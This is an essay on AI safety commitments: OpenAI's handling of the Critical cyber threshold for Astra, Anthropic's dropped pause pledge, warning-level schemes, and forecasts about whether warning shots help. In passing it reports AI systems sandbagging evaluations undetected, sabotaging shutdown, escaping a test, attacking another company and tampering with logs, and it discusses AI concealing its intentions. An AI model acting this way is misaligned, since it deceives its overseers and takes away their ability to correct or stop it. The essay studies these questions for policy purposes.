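A buffer doesn't help much if the model hides what it can do. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing, although this was in tests that pushed the model to evade them. OpenAI had committed to either finding a better way to test a model that might be holding back or assuming a conservative upper limit on its ability. That assumption is sensible, but the limit is largely a guess for a model that hides its abilities well.

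### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to stop developing any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and defines a High and a Critical level of capability for each. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

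OpenAI described its safeguards for the High level in detail. For the Critical level, it promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic pointed out that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

The gap was less serious than it sounds, because a halt is a definite response. But OpenAI had promised to halt only until it specified a standard, which it would write itself. Elsewhere in the framework, it promised safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. Everyone who judges whether the safeguards are good enough is inside OpenAI. A group of its leaders advises, senior management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

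The threshold began to matter in practice on the night of 6 August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that fell short of stricter security rules and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training. By 18 August some Astra training met the new rules, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. That day the company also said it would rewrite the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI described the stricter measures as part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the July attack.

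OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical in a post on 1 September. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the test material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. In the same post, OpenAI set out which threats its safeguards had to cover and concluded that the safeguards were good enough for release. It released Astra two days later.

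| What OpenAI wrote in 2025 | What it did in August and September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Halt development until it has specified a Critical standard | Paused the work that failed new security rules and continued the rest |
| Expect to update the framework before any model is Critical | Announced a rewrite on 18 August, when it already suspected that Astra was |
| Have adequate safeguards during development | Judged them adequate on 1 September, in the post that rated Astra Critical |

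Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the trigger fired. If it fired on 1 September, the safeguards were already in place and OpenAI did not have to halt. If it fired on 7 August, OpenAI had to halt and did so only partially. The wording supports either reading. OpenAI requires extra safeguards for models that it merely forecasts will become Critical, but its promise to halt appears only beside the definition of the threshold.

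OpenAI deserves some credit for acting on suspicion, as Karnofsky recommended, and for taking only a day to announce restrictions on a model it wanted to sell. The framework probably helped, because the company already had a definition of the danger and a group of people whose job was to apply it.

The weak part was the check. OpenAI wrote the standard, applied it and passed within 25 days. The result may have been right, but outsiders can't easily tell. In the framework, OpenAI committed to choosing a measure of how well each safeguard works and a level the safeguard has to reach. On 1 September it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. It did not report the required level, so readers can see that Astra did better than Sol but not whether it did well enough.

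A smaller rule, which OpenAI described in August, is more precise about both the trigger and the response. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In the 20 September incident, OpenAI took about two and a half hours after the alert to stop the run. If the alert was of this type, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

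### Anthropic and the pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar structure. It defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the American government's levels for handling dangerous organisms, and each level required stronger security and safeguards than the one below. Anthropic pledged to pause deployment and development whenever those measures fell behind its models' capabilities. The pledge had effects before any model triggered a pause. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic's statement that several of its teams, including security and red-teaming, had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time.

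Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on public roadmaps for safety work and on reports about the risks of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It also said that its capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it had hoped, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company would struggle to meet the strictest requirements without outside help.

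In 2024 Karnofsky suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause, allowing a developer to stop complying if a rival that made no such promises was close to building a more capable model. OpenAI's framework includes a narrower version, which lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and remain more careful than its rival.

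Anthropic's condition is looser than either of these, at least as Semafor describes it. Suppose two developers are equally advanced and equally careful. Under Karnofsky's clause, neither could excuse itself by pointing to the other, so both would have to stop. Under a policy of pausing only with a significant lead, both would carry on because neither has one.

Critics can fairly say that a promise is worth little if a company drops it when keeping it becomes expensive. Within months of the change, Anthropic had models that worried the Commerce Department enough to delay their release. Defenders can reply that a pledge nobody intends to honour is worse than none, because governments and the public may rely on it. If Anthropic had decided not to stop while others continued, it was better to say so in February than to reveal it in a crisis. This is a good defence of Anthropic's honesty, but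 it implies that voluntary promises fail where competition is closest.

Karnofsky never expected voluntary commitments to keep companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He hoped that developers would try them out and that legislators could write the workable ones into law, perhaps within about two years. When those two years ended in September 2026, American law still mostly required disclosure. California's law goes a little further by requiring large developers to comply with the safety plans they publish. A developer can still weaken its plan, but if the change is material, it has to publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

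A developer that changes its safety framework is not always retreating from its commitments. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe, who thought the company might now leave the issue to society and regulators or to its ordinary usage rules. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Karnofsky expected many early tests and safeguards to look ill-conceived within a year or two, so a ban on revisions would lock in mistakes. A developer could instead promise that any loosening would take effect only after six months, and never while a model was inside the buffer. This would let it correct bad rules while preventing it from loosening a rule that was about to constrain it.

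Some people in AI safety have proposed a harsher test, acting as though everyone had written if-then commitments years ago. In 2020 many of them would have listed a model that deceives its developers or pretends to share their goals as a reason to stop, and models have since done both in experiments. Developers can answer that they have since learned that such behaviour in a test is manageable. That may be true, but they should be able to name the evidence that changed their minds, since people also grow used to things that ought to worry them.

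### Warning levels without steps

OpenAI and Anthropic built their commitments mainly around what a model can do, whereas a scheme from the Institute for Security and Technology starts from what models have done. The scheme, set out in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to track threats. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, wrongly learned goals, and gradual drift in behaviour. Something counts as an "indication" only when someone has documented it. One example is Palisade Research's finding that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs.

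The warning levels run from 1 to 5, with 0 as the baseline, where nobody has seen any signs. The scheme is meant to help companies and governments agree on responses before a crisis. It gives them conditions that could trigger a commitment, but its designers attach no response to any level and leave the measures to later papers. The responses in the right-hand column of the table are invented to show how someone could complete the scheme.

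| Level | What people have observed | A step that could follow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests | Publish the finding and build a test for it |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several studies finding the same sign | Report to a regulator and monitor similar systems |
| 3 | A consistent pattern across deployments, or two indicators together | Withdraw the affected capability and hold larger training runs for outside review |
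| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment, or measurable harm | Shut down the affected models |
| 5 | Control has failed, corrections don't work, and harm is spreading | Isolate networks and begin an emergency response |

The drastic steps would have to come early. Tkeshelashvili and her colleagues warn that by level 4 the systems may already be in large-scale use, and that AI systems may act faster than people can respond. Before then, IST hopes policymakers can use the levels to judge when to pause and intervene.

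A government that required a shutdown at level 4 would soon face arguments about whether an incident had reached it. OpenAI's agents were taking a controlled test when they escaped in July, which suggests level 1. But they harmed another company, and Chris Painter of METR told the Senate that they had tried to interfere with logs. Harm and concealment are both signs of level 4. Under the scheme's wording, one sign can be enough, so level 4 seems the better reading, but OpenAI would have had a strong reason to argue for level 1.

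Tkeshelashvili and her colleagues expect people to lose control of AI gradually, while Karnofsky says that if-then commitments suit a few large catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. A rule that responds to a pattern of incidents across several companies could catch a gradual loss of control better than testing models one at a time, provided somebody receives reports from all the companies.

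### When the alarm is false

One of the scheme's models, the World Health Organization's pandemic phases, shows what can go wrong with a fixed response. Britain and other European countries had signed vaccine contracts that would take effect when the WHO declared phase 6, the highest. The phases measured how far a virus had spread, not how many people it killed. In June 2009 the WHO declared phase 6 for a strain of swine flu that proved mild for most people. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated roughly six million people.

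The contracts worked as their drafters intended, and if the virus had been as deadly as feared, they would have saved months. The trigger was at fault because it left out severity. The WHO revised its guidance in 2013 so that countries would act on their own assessments of the risk rather than automatically on the global phase.

A trigger can also turn out less reliable than its designers thought. Suppose a developer has promised to keep a system off the market whenever the invented signal from earlier fires, and then finds that it fires in 20% of safe cases instead of 10%. The probability of danger after an alarm is then 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%, just below the 33% at which the promised measure becomes worth taking.

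A two-step promise would be better. The developer would pause briefly after any alarm and run the second test from the earlier example, which a safe model passes 90% of the time and a dangerous one 40% of the time. If the model fails, the probability of danger rises to about 73% and the pause continues. If it passes, the probability falls to about 16% and the developer can go ahead. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it restricted work on Astra before settling whether the model was Critical.

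False alarms have also affected OpenAI's customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that its safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT may have to review the action, but when software uses Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. That is tolerable for a coding job but would be much worse in a hospital. Users who are interrupted too often will press the company to weaken the trigger.

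### Drafts and rehearsals

Governments can prepare too. A discussion of evidence-based AI policy in the newsletter Transformer describes a group of researchers' proposal for a blueprint that "maps different conditions that may arise in society" to possible policies. The conditions could be particular capabilities or harms. Some AI safety advocates also want a written plan for the first 72 hours, week and month after an incident, since the earliest plausible explanation of a crisis tends to stick. The plan would name who explains the event to the public, who briefs officials and which measure to request.

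A response drafted for one danger can be a poor fit for another. OpenAI's framework reserved its strictest promise for models rated Critical, and in July the company had not given any model that rating, yet its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest, and it admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

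Karnofsky replies to this objection that many dangers call for the same safeguards, so a company that secures its weights against one threat is partly protected against others that nobody has thought of. The July attack supports his argument, since stronger isolation and wider monitoring would have helped regardless of how capable the agents were. The argument is weaker for laws, which have to specify whom they bind and when. Someone preparing bills could draft several and note on each one which findings would make it the wrong choice. For instance, a bill on containing agents would suit an escape from a test but would do nothing about an attack that used published weights.

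Rehearsals test whether a plan works before anyone depends on it. IST ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talked through an imaginary loss of control, and identified a gap in knowledge about the consequences. A 2025 RAND report by Elika Somani and colleagues argues more broadly for emergency planning, including how to detect such an incident, whom to alert and how to contain it. According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised in 2023 to hold regular safety drills. The commentary also proposed giving four separate groups in the company a "big red button" to stop work in an emergency until others had time to consider.

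A drill can find faults that no one would notice in a written plan. Hugging Face's staff could have learned from a drill, rather than from a real attack, that commercial AI models would refuse to read their logs. A drill at OpenAI in the spring, in which someone playing the on-call engineer judged a mock message board harmless, might have shown how news of the agents' real message board could fail to reach the company's leaders.

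## How does counting only actionable warnings change estimates of AI risk?

Plans and rehearsals help only if a warning comes, somebody carries out the plan, and the plan is good enough. In October 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland estimated the probability of each step, in a comment on a post in which So8res doubted the value of warning shots. Lifland assumed that AI would cause a catastrophe if no warning came, and asked how likely one or more warning shots were to prevent it.

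### Two chains of guesses

Lifland estimated a 75% chance that a warning shot would happen and a 50% chance that the people most worried about AI would have a good plan for reacting to it. He estimated a 35% chance that they would have enough influence to get the plan carried out, and a 5% chance that it would then avert the catastrophe.

0.75 × 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0066

On these figures, warning shots had about a 0.66% chance of changing the outcome. Lifland wrote the comment quickly and called the 5% a gut-level guess.

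He thought a lack of plans was holding people back more than a lack of influence. If they worked on their plans until they had a 75% chance of a good one, the total would rise by a third of a percentage point, to 0.98%. Someone who sees a 10% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people by default would expect even that small gain to save about 2.6 million lives.

Even if a good plan were certain to exist, the total would rise to only 1.3%, because Lifland gave the plan just a 5% chance of being enough. A more drastic plan might be more likely to work but harder to get adopted. If it had a 20% chance of working and a 10% chance of being carried out, the total would be 0.75%, barely above Lifland's estimate.

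Thomas Larsen, who had asked Lifland to make his forecast before reading anyone else's, was more hopeful than Lifland. The 56% mentioned earlier was Larsen's estimate for the case in which a warning shot happens, which he thought unlikely.

| Step | Lifland | Larsen |
|---|---|---|
| A warning shot happens | 75% | Under 10% |
| People respond to it | 17.5% (a plan exists, 50%, and they can get it carried out, 35%) | 80% |
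| The response is enough | 5% | 70% |
| All the steps together | 0.66% | Under 5.6% |

Larsen and Lifland disagreed partly about who would respond. Larsen was thinking of AI researchers, who could change their own work, while Lifland was thinking of a small movement that would have to persuade other people. Their estimates also covered different cases, since Larsen's 70% includes those where researchers would have made AI safe without any warning, while Lifland counted only those where the warning made the difference. Larsen added that he held his 70% very loosely. Another commenter, NickGabs, gave a 20% chance that governments would take some action to reduce existential risk from AI, and a 5–10% chance that the action would reduce the risk meaningfully.

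These were individuals' rough guesses, made less than two months before the release of ChatGPT. If the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a warning shot, the first step has happened, so Lifland's total rises to 0.88% and Larsen's to 56%.

### Counting readiness twice

The actionability criterion combines Lifland's first three steps into one. Someone who counts only actionable warnings would give a 13% chance of a warning shot, where Lifland gave 75%. The two could still agree on everything except the meaning of "warning shot", because 13% multiplied by 5% is again about 0.66%.

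Using a figure without its definition leads to errors. A reader who starts from 13% and then discounts a second time for missing plans and weak influence will get 0.11%, nearly six times too low. A reader who starts from 75% and assumes that every warning shot brings a usable response will get 3.75%, nearly six times too high.

### What the count shows about the danger

Readers make a worse mistake if they use the number of actionable warnings to judge whether the danger is real. In an invented example, there is a 20% chance that AI development is dangerous, meaning that it will end in catastrophe unless somebody prevents it. A single warning appears in 75% of dangerous worlds and 5% of safe ones, and people can act on half of the warnings in each kind of world.

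If there has been no warning of any kind, the probability of danger falls to about 6%:

(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.05 / 0.81 ≈ 6%

If all anyone knows is that there has been no actionable warning, it falls only to about 14%:

(0.2 × 0.625) / (0.2 × 0.625 + 0.8 × 0.975) = 0.125 / 0.905 ≈ 14%

If there has been a warning that nobody could act on, it rises to about 79%:

(0.2 × 0.375) / (0.2 × 0.375 + 0.8 × 0.025) = 0.075 / 0.095 ≈ 79%

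An actionable warning would also raise the probability to 79%, because in this example the availability of a response does not depend on whether the danger is real.

The 14% is an average over two situations. Usually nothing alarming has happened, and the right figure is 6%. Occasionally someone has found alarming evidence but no remedy, and the right figure is 79%. Anyone who has read the incident report knows which situation they are in and has no reason to use the average. If alarming evidence has been found without a remedy, an official who hears "no warning shots so far" and concludes that nothing alarming has happened will lower her estimate to 6% when she should raise it to 79%.

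That difference should change what she does. In the earlier invented figures, keeping a system off the market was worthwhile when the probability of danger was above 33%. It may be impossible to recall the model that caused the incident, but at 79% a developer should hold back the next one.

If a society had prepared nothing, the count of actionable warnings would stay at zero no matter how many incidents occurred, and anyone who relied on that count would never move their estimate of AI risk from 20%.

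The example assumes that people can act on the same share of warnings in dangerous and safe worlds, which may be wrong. An AI that copies itself across the internet is harder to deal with than a chatbot that makes odd threats, and it is also much better evidence of danger. If people can act on only a third of the warnings in dangerous worlds but 90% of those in safe ones, an actionable warning raises the probability of danger to 58%, while one that nobody can act on raises it to 96%. Counting only actionable warnings would then leave out the strongest evidence of danger.

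Some warnings are hard to act on because they are vague, and vague warnings are weak evidence. If most warnings that can't be acted on were like that, leaving them out of a risk estimate would do little harm. But judging the strength of each piece of evidence directly would still be better than using the lack of a remedy as a rough guide to it.

Whether people can respond strongly affects a different estimate, the chance of averting catastrophe if the danger is real. In the next table, that chance is 40% after an actionable warning and 10% after a warning with no known response, since somebody might still find one in time. In this example, nobody tries to avert catastrophe without a warning.

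| What people have seen | Probability that the danger is real | Chance of averting catastrophe if it is | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| A warning nobody can act on | 79% | 10% | 71% |
| An actionable warning | 79% | 40% | 47% |

The actionability criterion belongs in the table's third column. Using it to decide what counts as a warning excludes the middle row, which is the worst news in the table.

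Public estimates of AI risk usually give only the final probability. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Two researchers could both say 10% for different reasons. One might think there is a 12.5% chance that the danger is real and a 20% chance of averting catastrophe if it is, while the other puts those chances at 50% and 80%. If Congress rejected a law they were both relying on, and each halved the chance of averting catastrophe, the first estimate would rise to about 11% and the second to 30%.

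### What a disaster would do to sceptics

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI how particular events would change their estimates of AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who report the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, chose the two groups because they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Over eight weeks the groups read background material, debated online and met in pairs on video calls.

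The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants.

Participants also forecast events that might happen by 2030, and estimated how likely catastrophe would be if each one happened. They spent about ten minutes on most of these questions and about an hour on four. In the single disaster, an AI system causes more than 10,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage within three days. The escalating disasters begin with an event that causes at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage, followed within three years by one that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage.

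| Event by 2030 | Time spent | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: catastrophe if it happens | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single disaster | 10 minutes | 3% | 0.25% | 17% | 32% |
| Escalating disasters | 10 minutes | 0.20% | 0.32% | 9% | 37% |
| Escalating disasters | 1 hour | 0.25% | 1.30% | 5% | 17% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1 hour | 1% | 1.00% | 25% | 25% |

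If the events did not happen, the median estimate of AI risk would stay at 0.10% among sceptics and would be 22% or 23% among concerned participants.

Sceptics can respond to a warning and still have a low estimate, because they start with such a low one. Their estimate would rise from 0.10% to 0.25% after an event in which an AI killed 10,000 people, or one in which a software failure did $10 billion of damage, even if no one died. That is a factor of 2.5, compared with about 1.5 for the concerned group. In the invented example, a warning was fifteen times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one. That evidence would raise an estimate of 20% to 79%, but an estimate of 0.10% only to 1.5%.

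The sceptics also had reasons to think a disaster would reveal little about extinction. They argued that killing everyone is very hard, that many things would have to go wrong quickly, and that people would respond well to early signs of harm. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance, about ten times the median for existential catastrophe.

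The concerned group's answers about escalating disasters are harder to interpret. The disasters raised the group's median estimate to 37% in the quick forecast but lowered it to 17% in the longer one. Participants seem to have considered both what the disasters would reveal about AI and what people would do afterwards. With more time to think, the concerned participants may have given more weight to the public reaction.

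Their estimates before and after the project show the same effect. Six of the eleven participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six gave policy responses as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public attention after GPT-4's release made a slowdown seem more likely. This participant had become more hopeful that people would avert the danger, which did not require new evidence that AI was safe.

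The study is small, and its medians hide wide differences, with the sceptics' final estimates ranging from 0.0001% to 2%. The participants may also answer differently now, after the incidents of 2026, and neither group resembles the legislators who would have to act. But the results show that well-informed people who have spent weeks on each other's arguments can still disagree greatly about what the same disaster means.

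### Should people wait and see?

Some people accept that AI might be dangerous but would put off expensive measures until a warning comes. This makes sense only if a warning is likely to come, people will recognise it, and they will have time to respond.

A lack of warnings is reassuring only if a dangerous AI would probably have revealed itself. An AI that wanted control and understood its position would have reason to behave well until it could succeed. If concealment meant that warnings appeared in only 30% of cases where AI was dangerous, and never where it was safe, then seeing none would lower the probability of danger only from 20% to about 15%.

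People may also explain a warning away. Oliver Habryka expected some to say that the company's chief executive was evil and that the incident showed nothing about AI systems in general. The forecasting study suggests that people will look to their own side for guidance. Of the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether superforecasters had changed their minds, and for the concerned group it was whether AI safety researchers had. If everyone waits for their peers, an incident may change few minds at first. Governments that wait for the experts to agree could fail to act through both of the escalating disasters, since the median estimates would still be 1.3% and 17%.

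In the earlier calculation, waiting for a signal was worse than buying a remedy immediately if the response had less than about a 39% chance of arriving in time. Lifland's guesses give only a 17.5% chance that a plan exists and people can get it carried out, without accounting for whether it would arrive in time. But the comparison makes immediate action look better than it was, because people without a plan or influence couldn't have bought the remedy in 2022 either. They could, however, have started drafting a plan and looking for allies instead of waiting.

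One reply is that advisers who take AI risk seriously will become more senior, so governments will respond better later. So8res had some sympathy for this, but thought anyone relying on it had to explain why those advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

The optimists' case begins with the claim that warnings will come early. Concerned participants in the forecasting study, asked to summarise the sceptics' best arguments, wrote that dangers will be apparent before they become critical, and that people will have time for trial and error before anyone builds an AI that could defeat humanity. The events of 2026 support the claim about early warnings, because AI systems deceived their testers and broke into other companies' computers while people could still shut them down. Anyone who expected AI to go from harmless to deadly without a stage in between should now be less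 confident.

Optimists can also point to remedies that came quickly. Within two days, AI agents found training methods that reduced known faults in models, and American nuclear companies set up an inspection body nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. LawrenceC, another commenter on the 2022 post, added that governments already know how to do many of the things people want from them, such as breaking up large companies or imposing sanctions. He thought governments would take AI more seriously than COVID-19 because they saw AI as a matter of national security.

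That last point could just as easily be a reason to worry. The commenter quanticle replied that American officials might accept the danger to stay ahead of China. Another, jacob_cannell, recalled that when scientists convinced governments that nuclear weapons were feasible, the governments hurried to build them. A warning that AI is powerful may likewise make governments hurry to build it.

The optimists have a good argument against adopting the most expensive measures now, at least for people who think catastrophe is very unlikely. Someone who puts its probability at 0.10%, or even 1.3%, is far below the hypothetical 33% threshold for keeping a system off the market. Early rules can also be badly designed, and they are hard to remove once companies and officials have adapted to them.

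There is still reason to prepare, because a drafted law or a rehearsed shutdown is more likely to be useful if warnings come early and people can find remedies quickly. People with very different estimates of AI risk can support preparing, just as they can support if-then commitments. One sceptic in the forecasting study thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

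Anyone who prefers to wait should also decide what they are waiting for. People who were waiting for an AI system to go rogue saw it happen in July 2026. They may reasonably think that the attack on Hugging Face did too little harm to justify a ban or a long pause, but then they should be able to describe an event that would. An official who would act only after an AI had killed 10,000 people could write down that threshold now, draft the order she would sign, and work out whether it could take effect before a second disaster.
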